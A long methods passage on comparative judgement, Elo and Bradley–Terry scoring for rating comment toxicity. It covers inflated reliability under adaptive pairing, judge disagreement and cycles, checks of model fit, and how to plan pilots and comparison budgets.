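SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) explain in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that the result is meant to be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. In a simulation, researchers can compare the result with the true reliability, which *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) defines as the squared correlation between the estimated and true scores.

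Kimbell (2021) recounts the dispute in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. In a 2009 trial led by Goldsmiths, University of London, 28 judges compared about 350 design portfolios. The first pairs were random, and the next rounds matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. After that, the software chose pairs in which one portfolio's estimated odds of winning were about two to one. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

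Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data, so random judgements could be mistaken for a precise measurement.

The inflation arises because adaptive pairing makes lucky early results less likely to be corrected. Suppose all the portfolios are equally good and one wins its first four comparisons by chance. Under random pairing, it then meets average opponents, wins half the time, and its score falls back. Under adaptive pairing, it meets other lucky portfolios. It still wins half the time, but because these opponents are rated highly, its estimated score stays high too. The estimated scores spread out, SD rises, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences.

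One way to check the reported reliability is to have two separate groups judge the same work and compare their scores. In one such test with essays, in which the International Baccalaureate, which runs school examinations, took part, the reported reliability was 0.95, but the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the groups. In two studies of mathematics work that used the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

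The software's developers accepted the criticism. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated different amounts of adaptivity and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. According to Kimbell, they recommended pairing items whose estimated scores are at least 1.5 to 2.5 natural units apart, and waiting until every item has had 12 to 15 comparisons before trusting the statistic. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 units and at least 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but still asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble.

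The information formula suggests that his doubt is justified for many studies. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 natural units (330 Elo points) realistic for such scores. If the scores follow a normal curve, random pairs carry about 50% of the maximum information, compared with 60% for a pair 1.5 units apart and 28% for a pair 2.5 units apart. So if the estimated gaps are accurate, pairing at the smaller recommended gap is only slightly more efficient than random pairing, and pairing at the larger one is less efficient.

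The case for adaptive pairing is stronger when judges can easily tell the items apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also simulated scores with a standard deviation of 6.6 units, where random pairs carry only about 17% of the maximum information. In that simulation, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

Kinnear and colleagues report that the inflation has led many researchers to avoid adaptive pairing. An inflated statistic doesn't make the ranking worse, but it can lead a team to stop judging too soon. If the toxicity team wants to use adaptive pairing, it could leave some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and test how well the scores predict the judges' choices on them. Scores fitted to coin-flip data would fail this test even if the reported reliability was high.

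## What do the scores mean when judges disagree?

Most of the guarantees in the last two sections assume that one latent score per item governs every judge's choices. This assumption fails when some judges answer carelessly, when judges have different values, or when their choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo still produces one number per item. Carelessness mostly makes the gaps between the numbers too small. Different values and cycles can change the order of the items, and collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't correct this.

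### Careless judges shrink the gaps

Suppose one answer in five is a coin flip, and careless judges see the same mix of pairs as everyone else. If one comment is 400 Elo points above another, careful judges would choose it 91% of the time, but it now wins 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 50%, or 83%. The gap estimated from that pair alone shrinks from 400 points to 272. Similarly, a gap of 100 points shrinks to 79, and a gap of 800 shrinks to 367. The gap estimated from any single pair can't exceed 382 points, because even the most one-sided pair produces at most a 90% majority.

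The comments keep their order because every win chance moves toward 50% without crossing it. The main drawback is the extra judging. A comparison between two nearly equal comments gives only 0.8², or 64%, of the usual information, so the team needs about 56% more comparisons. The problem is worse if careless judges handle particular comments, because the scores of those comments move toward the middle of the scale. The team can prevent this by assigning pairs to judges at random.

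### A weak majority can outvote a strong minority

Now suppose that every judge is careful. Comment A contains ordinary swearing, and comment B contains a coded slur that most readers don't recognise. On a scale of toxicity from 0 to 1, 60% of judges find A worse by 0.2. The other 40%, who recognise the slur, find B worse by 0.8. Each judge follows the Bradley–Terry curve with a sharpness of 10, the number that converts a gap in value into consistency of choice:

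P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × gap))

Judges in the first group pick A 88.1% of the time and judges in the second pick it 0.03% of the time, so A wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 0.03%, or about 53%, of all comparisons. But the average gap is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so B is more toxic on average. Elo ratings would put A about 20 points ahead, while the average gap corresponds to a 347-point lead for B.

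The error occurs because the logistic curve flattens. The second group's preference is four times as strong as the first group's, but it raises the chance of a consistent answer only from 88% to almost 100%. Adding more judges makes the wrong result more likely. A has a 96% chance of finishing ahead with 1,000 votes from different judges, and is almost certain to do so with 10,000.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when judges disagree, a single Bradley–Terry fit orders items by their average win rate against all the others, provided every pair is equally likely to be compared. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The paper gives the example of a chatbot used by college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their choices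 removes information that matters a great deal to a minority.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges always rank three comments A, B, C, and 40% always rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, but B has the higher average win rate, 70% to A's 60%, because B always beats C. A batch fit puts B about 53 points above A. If the team removes C from the study, A comes first.

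Disagreement doesn't always distort the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted scores rank items by their average value if judges' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, except with some unusual distributions. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The slur doesn't, because judges disagree about it far more than they disagree about swearing.

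### How many times must each judge answer?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much value can be lost because votes don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose 2% of judges give one item a value of 1 and the others 0, while the other 98% of judges give that item 0 and the others about 0.004. With a sharpness of 10, every pair splits exactly 50–50. The votes therefore don't distinguish the first item from the rest, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

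When there are many items and each judge makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best possible average value. More comparisons per judge don't improve this guarantee for a standard Bradley–Terry fit, which pools the votes and ignores who cast them.

A method that keeps each judge's answers together can do better. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how often each judge must compare the same pair on the same task before the order by average value becomes recoverable. If a judge picks A with probability p, the judge's gap in value is

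(1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

where β is the sharpness. The obvious method estimates this gap for each judge, limits it to the possible range and averages the results. The limit cuts off errors on one side only, which biases the average. To keep the bias below the smallest gap between two items' average values, this method needs a number of repeats that grows at least as 1/gap².

A better method replaces the estimate for a judge who picks A in W of d repeats with

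(1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

On average, this gives the first d terms of an infinite series for the true gap. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needs to grow only as log(1/gap).

Aiyer and Shao also proved that no method can work with slower growth. With d answers per judge, the votes determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages and still have average gaps with opposite signs.

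A few repeats may not be enough, despite the logarithm. The table shows the better method's average estimate for the slur example with unlimited judges. A positive number wrongly puts A ahead.

| Repeats per judge | Estimated average gap, A minus B |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | +0.006 |
| 4 | +0.008 |
| 8 | −0.0001 |
| 20 | −0.025 |
| 100 | −0.086 |
| True value | −0.200 |

Judges who recognise the slur would pick A only about once in 3,000 answers. Eight repeats would therefore rarely include a reversal, and a series that short can't distinguish these judges' strong preference from a moderate one. Aiyer and Shao's growth law holds the sharpness fixed, and its constant can be large when judges are very consistent.

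A third method, called Russian Roulette, draws a random number of repeats for each judge. Most judges answer only once or twice, and the long series get extra weight to make up for their rarity. The average number of repeats stays constant as the gap shrinks, although the longest series still have to grow as log(1/gap). In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24. The number of judges still has to grow roughly as 1/gap².

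### Can people supply such repeats?

These results require a judge's repeated answers to be independent, as if the judge had forgotten the earlier ones. But a person who sees the same two comments again will often remember the first answer or repeat the same reasoning. Gölz and colleagues' model allows a judge's answers about the same pair to be perfectly correlated, in which case 100 repeats carry no more information than one.

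Few platforms collect repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their experiments used simulated votes, some based on scores fitted to Arena data, so the results don't show whether people can give independent answers.

The method also requires a value for sharpness, and it uses the same value for everyone. This is a strong assumption, because a judge with a sharpness of 40 and a gap of 0.2 answers exactly like one with a sharpness of 10 and a gap of 0.8. If the people who recognise the slur are more decisive than the other judges, the method counts their decisiveness as strength of feeling.

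Stronger assumptions about the population can replace the repeats. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) minimises the number of wrongly predicted choices instead of using the log-likelihood. In its simulations with artificial personas, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. According to Aiyer and Shao, the method relies on a symmetry in how judges differ. The slur example lacks that symmetry, because the majority prefers one comment and the average favours the other.

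For the toxicity team, asking judges how much worse one comment is than another would probably be more practical than asking the same question twenty times. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary least-squares regression on numerical values recovers the average even when judges disagree. Judges would use the scale differently, a problem that simple comparisons avoid, but the team could estimate those differences from judges who rate many pairs.

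### When the win rate is the right target

All of this treats the average value as the truth and the win rate as a flawed measurement of it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for the win rate instead. They set two requirements for evaluating a model that generates text. When the model and its competitor each give one fixed answer, the evaluation must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's answer. When answers, prompts or competitors vary, it must weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate, or an average of some increasing function of the win chances, meets both requirements. Any other measure needs assumptions that the preference data don't contain.

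This is a good argument when a study's question is about shares of people. If the toxicity team wants to know which comment a randomly chosen reader would call worse, the answer is A, and 53% is the correct figure. The team doesn't have to decide whether one reader's 0.8 means the same as another's.

The average value also creates a political problem, because it lets a small group with extreme preferences decide the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be quite dangerous, even though their example shows the harm of ignoring such a group. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average value is the right target.

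The choice depends on what the scores are for. A moderator who wants to remove what most readers find offensive can use win rates, but one who wants to limit total harm needs some measure of how strongly people are affected, because a slur may hurt the people it targets far more than swearing bothers everyone else. Narimanzadeh and colleagues aim to estimate the average perception among judges, but when judges' values differ, Elo ratings may not even put items in the order of those averages.

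A win rate also depends on the opponents, so they have to be specified. Adding fifty mild comments to a collection changes every comment's average win rate, and can change the comments' ranking when judges' values differ.

### Cycles make the ranking depend on the pairs

Judges can produce a cycle even when each judge is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. If a third of them rank the comments A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

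Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan studied how Elo handles intransitive data in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024). If the win chances and pairing probabilities stay fixed and the comparisons connect all the items, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. A batch fit would give the same ratings. But unless the win chances fit the model exactly, the ratings depend on how often judges compare each pair.

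Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table shows the ratings when judges compare all three pairs equally often and when they never compare one pair.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three, equally often | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| A–B and B–C | 1647 | 1500 | 1353 |
| B–C and C–A | 1353 | 1647 | 1500 |
| C–A and A–B | 1500 | 1353 | 1647 |

Any of the three comments can come first. In the second row, the ratings predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but C actually wins 70% of their comparisons. Adaptive pairing makes this harder to control, because the ratings influence which pairs come next and those pairs change the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this feedback is why the ratings may fail to converge.

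### Detecting a poor fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any triangle of items add up to zero:

ln odds(A beats B) + ln odds(B beats C) + ln odds(C beats A) = 0

In the 70% cycle, the sum is 2.54. With 100 votes on each pair, its standard error is about 0.38, so the sum clearly differs from zero. With ten votes per pair, the standard error rises to 1.2 and the evidence for a difference is weak.

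One vote per pair is too little to tell whether a particular triangle is cyclic, since three equal items form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. The share of cycles across many triangles can still be evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. If the team collects 10,000 judgements on random pairs of its 1,000 comments, it will have about 1,300 complete triangles, mostly with one vote per side. Under the model with independent votes, at most 25% of them should be cycles on average. A much larger share would count against the model, but a share below 25% would not confirm it.

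Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, fit scores to the observed differences across all pairs by least squares and use the part the scores don't explain as a measure of inconsistency. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, so that each log-odds is 1. There is no cycle, but given the first two results, the model would predict that A beats C 88% of the time. The least-squares scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, and they leave 11% of the total squared differences unexplained. If C beat A 73% of the time instead, the results would form a pure cycle and the scores would leave 100% unexplained.

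The method also separates inconsistency within triangles from inconsistency around longer loops. If nearly all the inconsistency lies within triangles, the order of items ranked close together is unreliable, but items far apart are probably in the right order. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who can't agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but nearly all prefer caviar and truffles to any of them.

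Random noise also leaves a remainder, and in a sparse study it may account for most of the total. The team could simulate new votes from its fitted scores, repeat the calculation and see whether the real remainder is larger than the simulated ones. It could also check the predictions against votes held out of the fit, as suggested for adaptive pairing. Comments with a predicted 75% chance of winning should win about 75% of the time.

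Mixed preferences can pass all these tests. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for pooled choices to fit one Bradley–Terry scale. Each item must have a positive strength such that, for every pair, the odds of one item beating the other equal the ratio of their strengths. The condition concerns only the pooled win chances, so it can hold even when judges disagree. If half the judges rank three comments A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and three equal scores fit perfectly. The slur example also fits perfectly, because a single pair always does. A good fit therefore shows that the scores summarise the win rates well, but it doesn't show that the judges agree.

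Pukdee and colleagues connect this condition to how a dataset was made. If the winner and loser in each record are statistically independent, the choices fit one scale, and an item's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Strong dependence, such as when someone wrote each winning text by editing the losing one, is a sign that the choices may not fit one scale. Dependence is difficult to test for when the items are complex, such as long texts.

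When the condition fails, the fit converges to the scale whose predictions are closest to the true win chances, with more weight on the pairs judges compare most often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted win chances was 2.8 percentage points when the condition held and 6.6 when it didn't. The scores had settled about equally well in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model is right.

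*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a model that gives each item several numbers and can represent cycles, but those numbers no longer translate directly into a ranking.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

Some models estimate the judges as well as the items. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each judge a quality q between 0 and 1. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and flips a coin otherwise:

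P(judge picks A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q)/2

The computer starts with rough values and alternates between two steps. It first weights each vote by the probability that it is a real judgement rather than a coin flip. For a judge with q = 0.6, a vote for an item with a 90% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.73, and a vote for its opponent gets 0.23. It then uses these weights to update the items' scores, and updates each judge's quality from the average weight of that judge's votes.

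The researchers tested the model on screened and unscreened judges' comparisons of compressed images. They repeatedly resampled the votes and checked how often each method's top-ranked item was the same as with the full data.

| Judges | Bradley–Terry | With judge quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 61.9% |
| Both together | 75.1% | 99.3% |

These percentages measure stability, and a method can be stable and wrong. The one check on accuracy was the original, uncompressed image, which should come first. With votes from unscreened judges alone, only the model that accounts for judge quality ranked it first. Over the whole order, the two methods were about equally stable with these judges. For each method, the rankings from resampled votes had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with its full-data ranking. The model that accounts for judge quality needs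 several judges with many comparisons each, and it adds little when all the judges are careful.

The main danger of reweighting judges is that it measures reliability by agreement with the consensus. In the slur example, 40% of the judges are careful and well informed, but they disagree with the majority about coded language. If many pairs depend on such language, the model will lower these judges' quality scores. Excluding them would raise A's lead from 20 points to 347, moving it even further from the average view. *am-ELO* (2025) goes beyond reweighting and removes judges whose estimated ability is negative or below a threshold. It also suggests that platforms could pay judges in proportion to their ability, which would reward them for guessing what the majority thinks.

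Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden disagreement without knowing who cast each vote. Their model gives each item a distribution of values instead of a single score, and they calculate how much of the total variation comes from differences between items. They tested it on choices between chatbot answers, where raters had judged half the data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the model, that share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A low share doesn't by itself show that raters disagreed, because careless answers lower it too.

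The toxicity team could tell careless judges from those with a different view by including a few pairs with obvious answers and repeating some others after a delay. Careless judges will fail the obvious pairs and contradict themselves on the repeated ones. Judges with a different view will pass the obvious pairs, give the same answers to the repeated ones and tend to agree with one another. The team can safely give less weight to the careless judges, and it could fit a separate set of scores for those with a different view.

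## How many comparisons should a study plan for?

Growth rates show how a budget should change with the number of items, but not how large it should be. That also depends on how far apart the items are and how much the judges disagree, which a study can measure in a pilot. The toxicity team could plan its budget in six steps:

1. Decide what the scores are for and how accurate they must be.
2. Have judges compare a small random sample of the comments.
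3. Plot accuracy against the number of comparisons, using judgements that the fit hasn't seen.
4. Work out how the number needed grows with the number of items, preferably from pilots of two sizes.
5. Add a margin for the pilot's own error.
6. Write down when judging will stop before it starts.

### Choosing a target

How fast the number of comparisons must grow with the number of items, N, depends largely on the study's goal. Giving a fixed share of items the correct yes/no label takes a number of comparisons proportional to N, while keeping the error small on every score takes a number proportional to N log N. The goal also determines how to measure accuracy. A team that splits comments into two halves can use F1, but a team that wants a top ten should count how many of the ten are right.

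The same target for rank correlation can be stricter when there are fewer items. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 human comparisons of seven systems that read Indian languages aloud, then checked how many raters were needed for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. About 100 raters were enough for seven systems, but five systems took about 200. The correlation measure may explain part of the difference. Swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.96 among seven items and to 0.90 among five, so the five-system ranking had to be free of mistakes more often. The 95% intervals around the scores were still 17 to 21 points wide on average, so the order became stable before the sizes of the gaps did.

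As a rule of thumb, a study can start with ten comparisons per item, which Kinnear and colleagues found generally sufficient when they analysed 101 datasets. They also recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

The rule works only if the items differ enough. Reliability is roughly s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the typical error. If s is 330 Elo points, which Bramley considers realistic for students' work, ten random comparisons per item give an error of about 155 points and a reliability of 0.82. If s is only 100 points, ten comparisons per item give a reliability of about 0.42.

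### Running the pilot

Narimanzadeh and colleagues recommend a pilot in which judges compare every pair in a representative sample of the items, more than once if possible. The study team then runs Elo on random subsets of the answers to find how many comparisons it needs to reach the target accuracy. Narimanzadeh and colleagues warn that a different question or population of judges may need its own pilot.

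The pilot should also use the same mix of judges as the main study. In *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) asked veterinary students and workplace supervisors which of two characteristics mattered more for students starting clinical work. They tracked how often people's choices agreed with the current Elo ratings. With a single group of respondents, a stable ranking appeared to need at least 20 people making 50 comparisons each. When the researchers pooled students and supervisors, the agreement took about 75 people to level off.

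Repeating questions shows how much of the noise comes from individual judges, but the result depends on how long a study waits before repeating them. In a separate test by Routh and colleagues, six veterinary educators gave the same answer 92% of the time when a pair came up again in the same session with the order reversed, possibly in part because they remembered their first answers. When they retook the whole test eight weeks later, they gave the same answer 74% of the time.

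### Measuring accuracy without reusing judgements

To plot accuracy fairly, the team can split the pilot's judges at random into two groups. It fits reference scores to one group's answers, then fits scores to larger and larger samples of the other group's answers and compares each set with the reference. No judge then contributes to both the reference and the scores compared with it.

A ranking can look much more accurate than it is when it is checked against another ranking that uses some of the same judgements. When Zhao and colleagues left out one of the five specialists who compared each set of paintings, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.975 with the full panel's. When they split the five into two separate groups, the groups' rankings correlated at only 0.836. Smaller groups are less reliable, but correcting for group size raises the second correlation only to 0.91.

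Comparing two scoring methods on the same answers has the same weakness, because it shows whether the methods agree but does not show whether new judges would produce the same ranking. Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2022), in *Using Elo Rating as a Metric for Comparative Judgement in Educational Assessment*, asked 40 people to compare ten tweets about Brexit in pairs and choose the funnier one. The Elo and Bradley–Terry scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.96, which means that the two rankings disagreed about a single pair of tweets.

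The correlation between two independent halves of the data is called split-half reliability. If r is that correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of all the data together:

reliability of the full data = 2r/(1 + r)

The square root of the full data's reliability is the expected correlation between their scores and error-free scores. If two halves correlate at 0.64, for example, the full data have a reliability of 0.78 and should correlate at about 0.88 with error-free scores. Error-free scores reflect what this population of judges would say on average, including any prejudice they share.

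A single random split can give a high correlation by chance, so studies average the results of many splits. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents into halves 1,000 times. On one measure, the two halves correlated at 0.35 with each other, while a language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half. The predictions can do better because they contain no sampling error. An error-free prediction could correlate with a half at up to √0.35, or about 0.59.

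It also matters whether a study splits its texts or its judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human choices between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, split the source texts. This tests whether the result would hold for other texts, but the same judges can appear in both halves. For a study of what people in general think, splitting the judges is more important.

No More Marking, which provides comparative judging software, recommends in its guide *Reliability* that researchers report the correlation between two independent groups of judges alongside scale separation reliability. According to the guide, this doubles the number of judgements needed. A team that can't collect twice as many judgements can split its existing judges into two groups and apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the correlation between them.

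The team can also test the fit by predicting the choices of people whose judgements it didn't use. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, a ranking of journals and other venues from everyone else in a field predicted a respondent's choices 66.5% of the time in computer science and 79.2% in economics. Respondents contradicted their own rankings in only 3.3% of comparisons, so most of the errors came from differences between people, and more judgements would not bring these figures close to 100%. Even if the scores were exactly right, the better item would win only about 83% of comparisons between random pairs when the scores have a standard deviation of 347 Elo points. The team should therefore look for the point where accuracy levels off as judgements are added, rather than for a high percentage.

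### Putting intervals on the scores

A bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the study. Each round resamples the judgements and refits the scores. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of an item's scores form its interval. LMSYS used this method for Chatbot Arena, and Anand and colleagues used it with 500 rounds.

If each judge answers many questions, the interval should be calculated by resampling whole judges instead of single judgements. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, 25 people each made the same five choices between pairs of people described by their acts, and 78 of the 125 answers (62.4%) matched the models' preference. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about 54% to 71%, which seems to rule out an even split. The researchers resampled whole participants, and their interval of 49% to 76% includes an even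 split.

Anand and colleagues ranked one system above another only if the two systems' intervals didn't overlap. This rule is stricter than it looks, requiring about 99.4% confidence in the order if the two scores have equal and independent errors. A team that only needs to know whether comment A is worse than comment B can instead count how often A ranks as worse across the bootstrap rounds.

### From 41 items to 1,000

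Suppose a pilot of 41 comments reaches the team's target after 300 comparisons, or 14.6 per comment. The number needed for 1,000 comments then depends on the growth law:

- Linear growth: 300 × 1,000/41 ≈ 7,300
- N log N growth: 300 × (1,000 ln 1,000)/(41 ln 41) ≈ 13,600
- Growth with the number of pairs: 300 × 499,500/820 ≈ 183,000

The table gives the cost at the $0.20 per judgement that Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid. It also gives each law's prediction for a second pilot four times as large as the first.

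| Growth law | Comparisons for 164 items | Comparisons for 1,000 items | Per item, for 1,000 | Cost for 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 1,200 | 7,300 | 15 | $1,460 |
| N log N | 1,650 | 13,600 | 27 | $2,720 |
| Number of pairs | 4,890 | 183,000 | 365 | $36,600 |

At $12 an hour, $0.20 pays for one minute. Comparing short items can cost less. Half of the people in the veterinary survey finished it within 14.1 minutes, which is about 17 seconds for each of the 50 comparisons, even counting the time they spent answering some questions about themselves.

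The team could also start from a budget and work out how many comments it can rate. $2,000 would buy 10,000 judgements, enough for about 1,370 comments if the number of judgements needed grows linearly with the number of comments, or 760 if it grows as N log N.

A pilot at one size can't show which growth law is right, because all of them pass through the same point. The team could run a second pilot with 164 comments, using only comparisons within that sample. Reaching the target after about 1,300 comparisons would rule out growth with the number of pairs. It would be harder to distinguish between the two laws that predict 1,200 and 1,650 comparisons. If each pilot's figure has a standard error of 10%, the difference between these laws is only a little over twice the standard error of the ratio of the two figures. With a standard error of 20%, the result could easily favour the wrong law.

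The larger pilot is still useful even if it can't settle the question, because it shortens the extrapolation. The N log N forecast for 1,000 comments is 86% higher than the linear one when starting from 41 comments, but only 35% higher when starting from 164. The final fit can also include the pilot judgements if the pilot comments are part of the full collection.

For a yes/no split, the team has good reason to expect linear growth. It could still budget for the N log N figure, because the extra $1,260 or so is small compared with the cost of recruiting judges again if it collects too few judgements.

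### Adding a margin

The pilot's figure of 300 comparisons is itself an estimate. Suppose resampling the pilot's judges gives a range of 230 to 400. Planning from the upper end, 400, raises the forecasts for 1,000 comments to about 9,800 comparisons under linear growth and 18,100 under N log N growth.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, took this approach to deciding how many ratings each drawing needed. The researchers used the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

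kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In one study of drawings, the researchers wanted a reliability of at least 0.75. They estimated ρ in a first batch and used its lower 95% confidence bound in the formula, rather than the estimate. This gave 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and eight for whether people could recognise the subject, so they collected 12 for both.

The formula also works for comparisons as long as the number of items stays the same and the team chooses pairs at random. Suppose a pilot has a reliability of 0.6, with a lower bound of 0.5, and the target is 0.8. The study would need 2.7 times as many comparisons per item based on the estimate of 0.6, or four times as many based on the lower bound.

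The veterinary survey collected more comparisons than it needed for a reliability of 0.8. Routh and colleagues split 134 people from one group into halves, each of which had made 3,350 comparisons of the 91 characteristics, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.92. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 1,170 comparisons would have given a reliability of 0.8, with each characteristic appearing in about 26 of them. The minimum of 20 people making 50 comparisons each would have given about 0.77, and the 40 people per group that the researchers aimed for would have given 0.87.

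### Deciding when to stop

A team that checks its accuracy after every batch and stops as soon as it reaches the target will often stop on a lucky result. It should decide in advance when to check, which measure to use and the maximum budget. For example, the toxicity team could check after 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000 comparisons. It would stop at the first check where the lower bound of its accuracy on held-out judgements reaches the target, or after 18,000 comparisons if none does. If it runs out of money before reaching the target, it should report the accuracy it achieved.

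Stable ratings are a poor signal to stop collecting comparisons. The study of moral choices had an optional rule to end a run early once the ratings stopped changing, but it never triggered. Ratings with a fixed K never settle completely, so a study may never meet a strict rule. With a very small K, ratings can look stable while still far from the true scores.

The levelling-off that Routh and colleagues looked for can also mislead, because their index may level off while the scores are still improving, particularly for items with similar scores. The index measures how often choices agree with the ratings, and disagreement between judges limits how high it can go. Split-half reliability doesn't have this problem, because it keeps rising as the errors in the scores shrink.

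If the team chooses its pairs adaptively, it should run these checks on a separate set of random pairs, since adaptive pairing can inflate the usual reliability statistic.

### What real studies collected

The table compares four studies. The last column gives the typical error in Elo points, calculated as 347 divided by the square root of the number of judgements per item. This assumes that all the judgements are independent and every pair is evenly matched, so real errors would be larger.

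| Study | Items | Judges | Comparisons | Per item | Typical error at best |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues, one category and criterion | 50 paintings | Human: 5 specialists | 3,060 | 122 | 31 |
| Zhao and colleagues, budget check | 50 paintings | AI model | 612 | 24 | 70 |
| *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, each model | 229 acts | AI model | 1,717 | 15 | 90 |
| Routh and colleagues | 91 characteristics | Human: 901 students and supervisors | 45,050 | 990 | 11 |
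| Gray and colleagues | 10 tweets | Human: 40 people | about 200 | 40 | 55 |

The budgets range from 15 to 990 comparisons per item, and the number of items explains little of this variation. Routh and colleagues needed a large total because they planned to compare the views of different groups, and each group needs its own reliable ratings.

Zhao and colleagues had specialists compare 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. Their check that half the pairs were enough, described earlier, used a vision-language model instead of human judges, so it doesn't measure how much specialists disagree. That disagreement is the main thing to allow for when choosing the number of comparisons. The study was safer than the check suggests, because five specialists judged every pair.

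The study of moral acts planned about 15 comparisons per act. With K = 32 and evenly matched pairs, 15 comparisons remove only about half the error in an act's starting rating, so the ratings of extreme acts probably ended too close to the average.

Gray and colleagues proposed Elo for marking students' work, but they tested it on short jokes rather than essays. Forty comparisons per item may be far too many for essays that differ widely, or too few for essays of similar quality. Walland and Benton measured 3.7 minutes per comparison for essays, and at that rate 40 comparisons per essay would take more than an hour of judging for each one.

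### Signs that the budget is too small

The team can look for three problems in its data before it trusts the scores:

- The comparison graph is in separate pieces. In the painting study, any two paintings had either met or shared an opponent. With 7,300 random comparisons of 1,000 comments, chance would almost never leave a comment out, so a separate group probably means that the team assigned pairs badly, for instance by giving each judge a fixed batch of comments.
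- Some items have only wins or only losses. The study of moral acts used 20 of its acts to describe people with two acts each. In 24 of the 200 combinations of these acts with ten models, the act had won or lost every comparison. The study's main result was that an extreme good act counts for more than its own rating predicts, by 35 Elo points on average. Without the affected descriptions, this rose to 43 points. A bootstrap doesn't reveal the problem, because an item that has won every comparison also wins every comparison in every resample.
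- Ranks change when the team reshuffles the judgements. Even with 122 judgements per painting, repeated Elo runs on the full data in the painting study had a correlation of 0.991 instead of 1. Routh and colleagues averaged 500 random orders to reduce this variation.

Ranks can change after reshuffling because of Elo's updates, even when the team has enough judgements. This is the cause if averaging over many orders or switching to a batch fit stabilises the ranks, and they stay stable when the team resamples the judges. If the ranks still change when the team resamples the judges, it needs more judgements.
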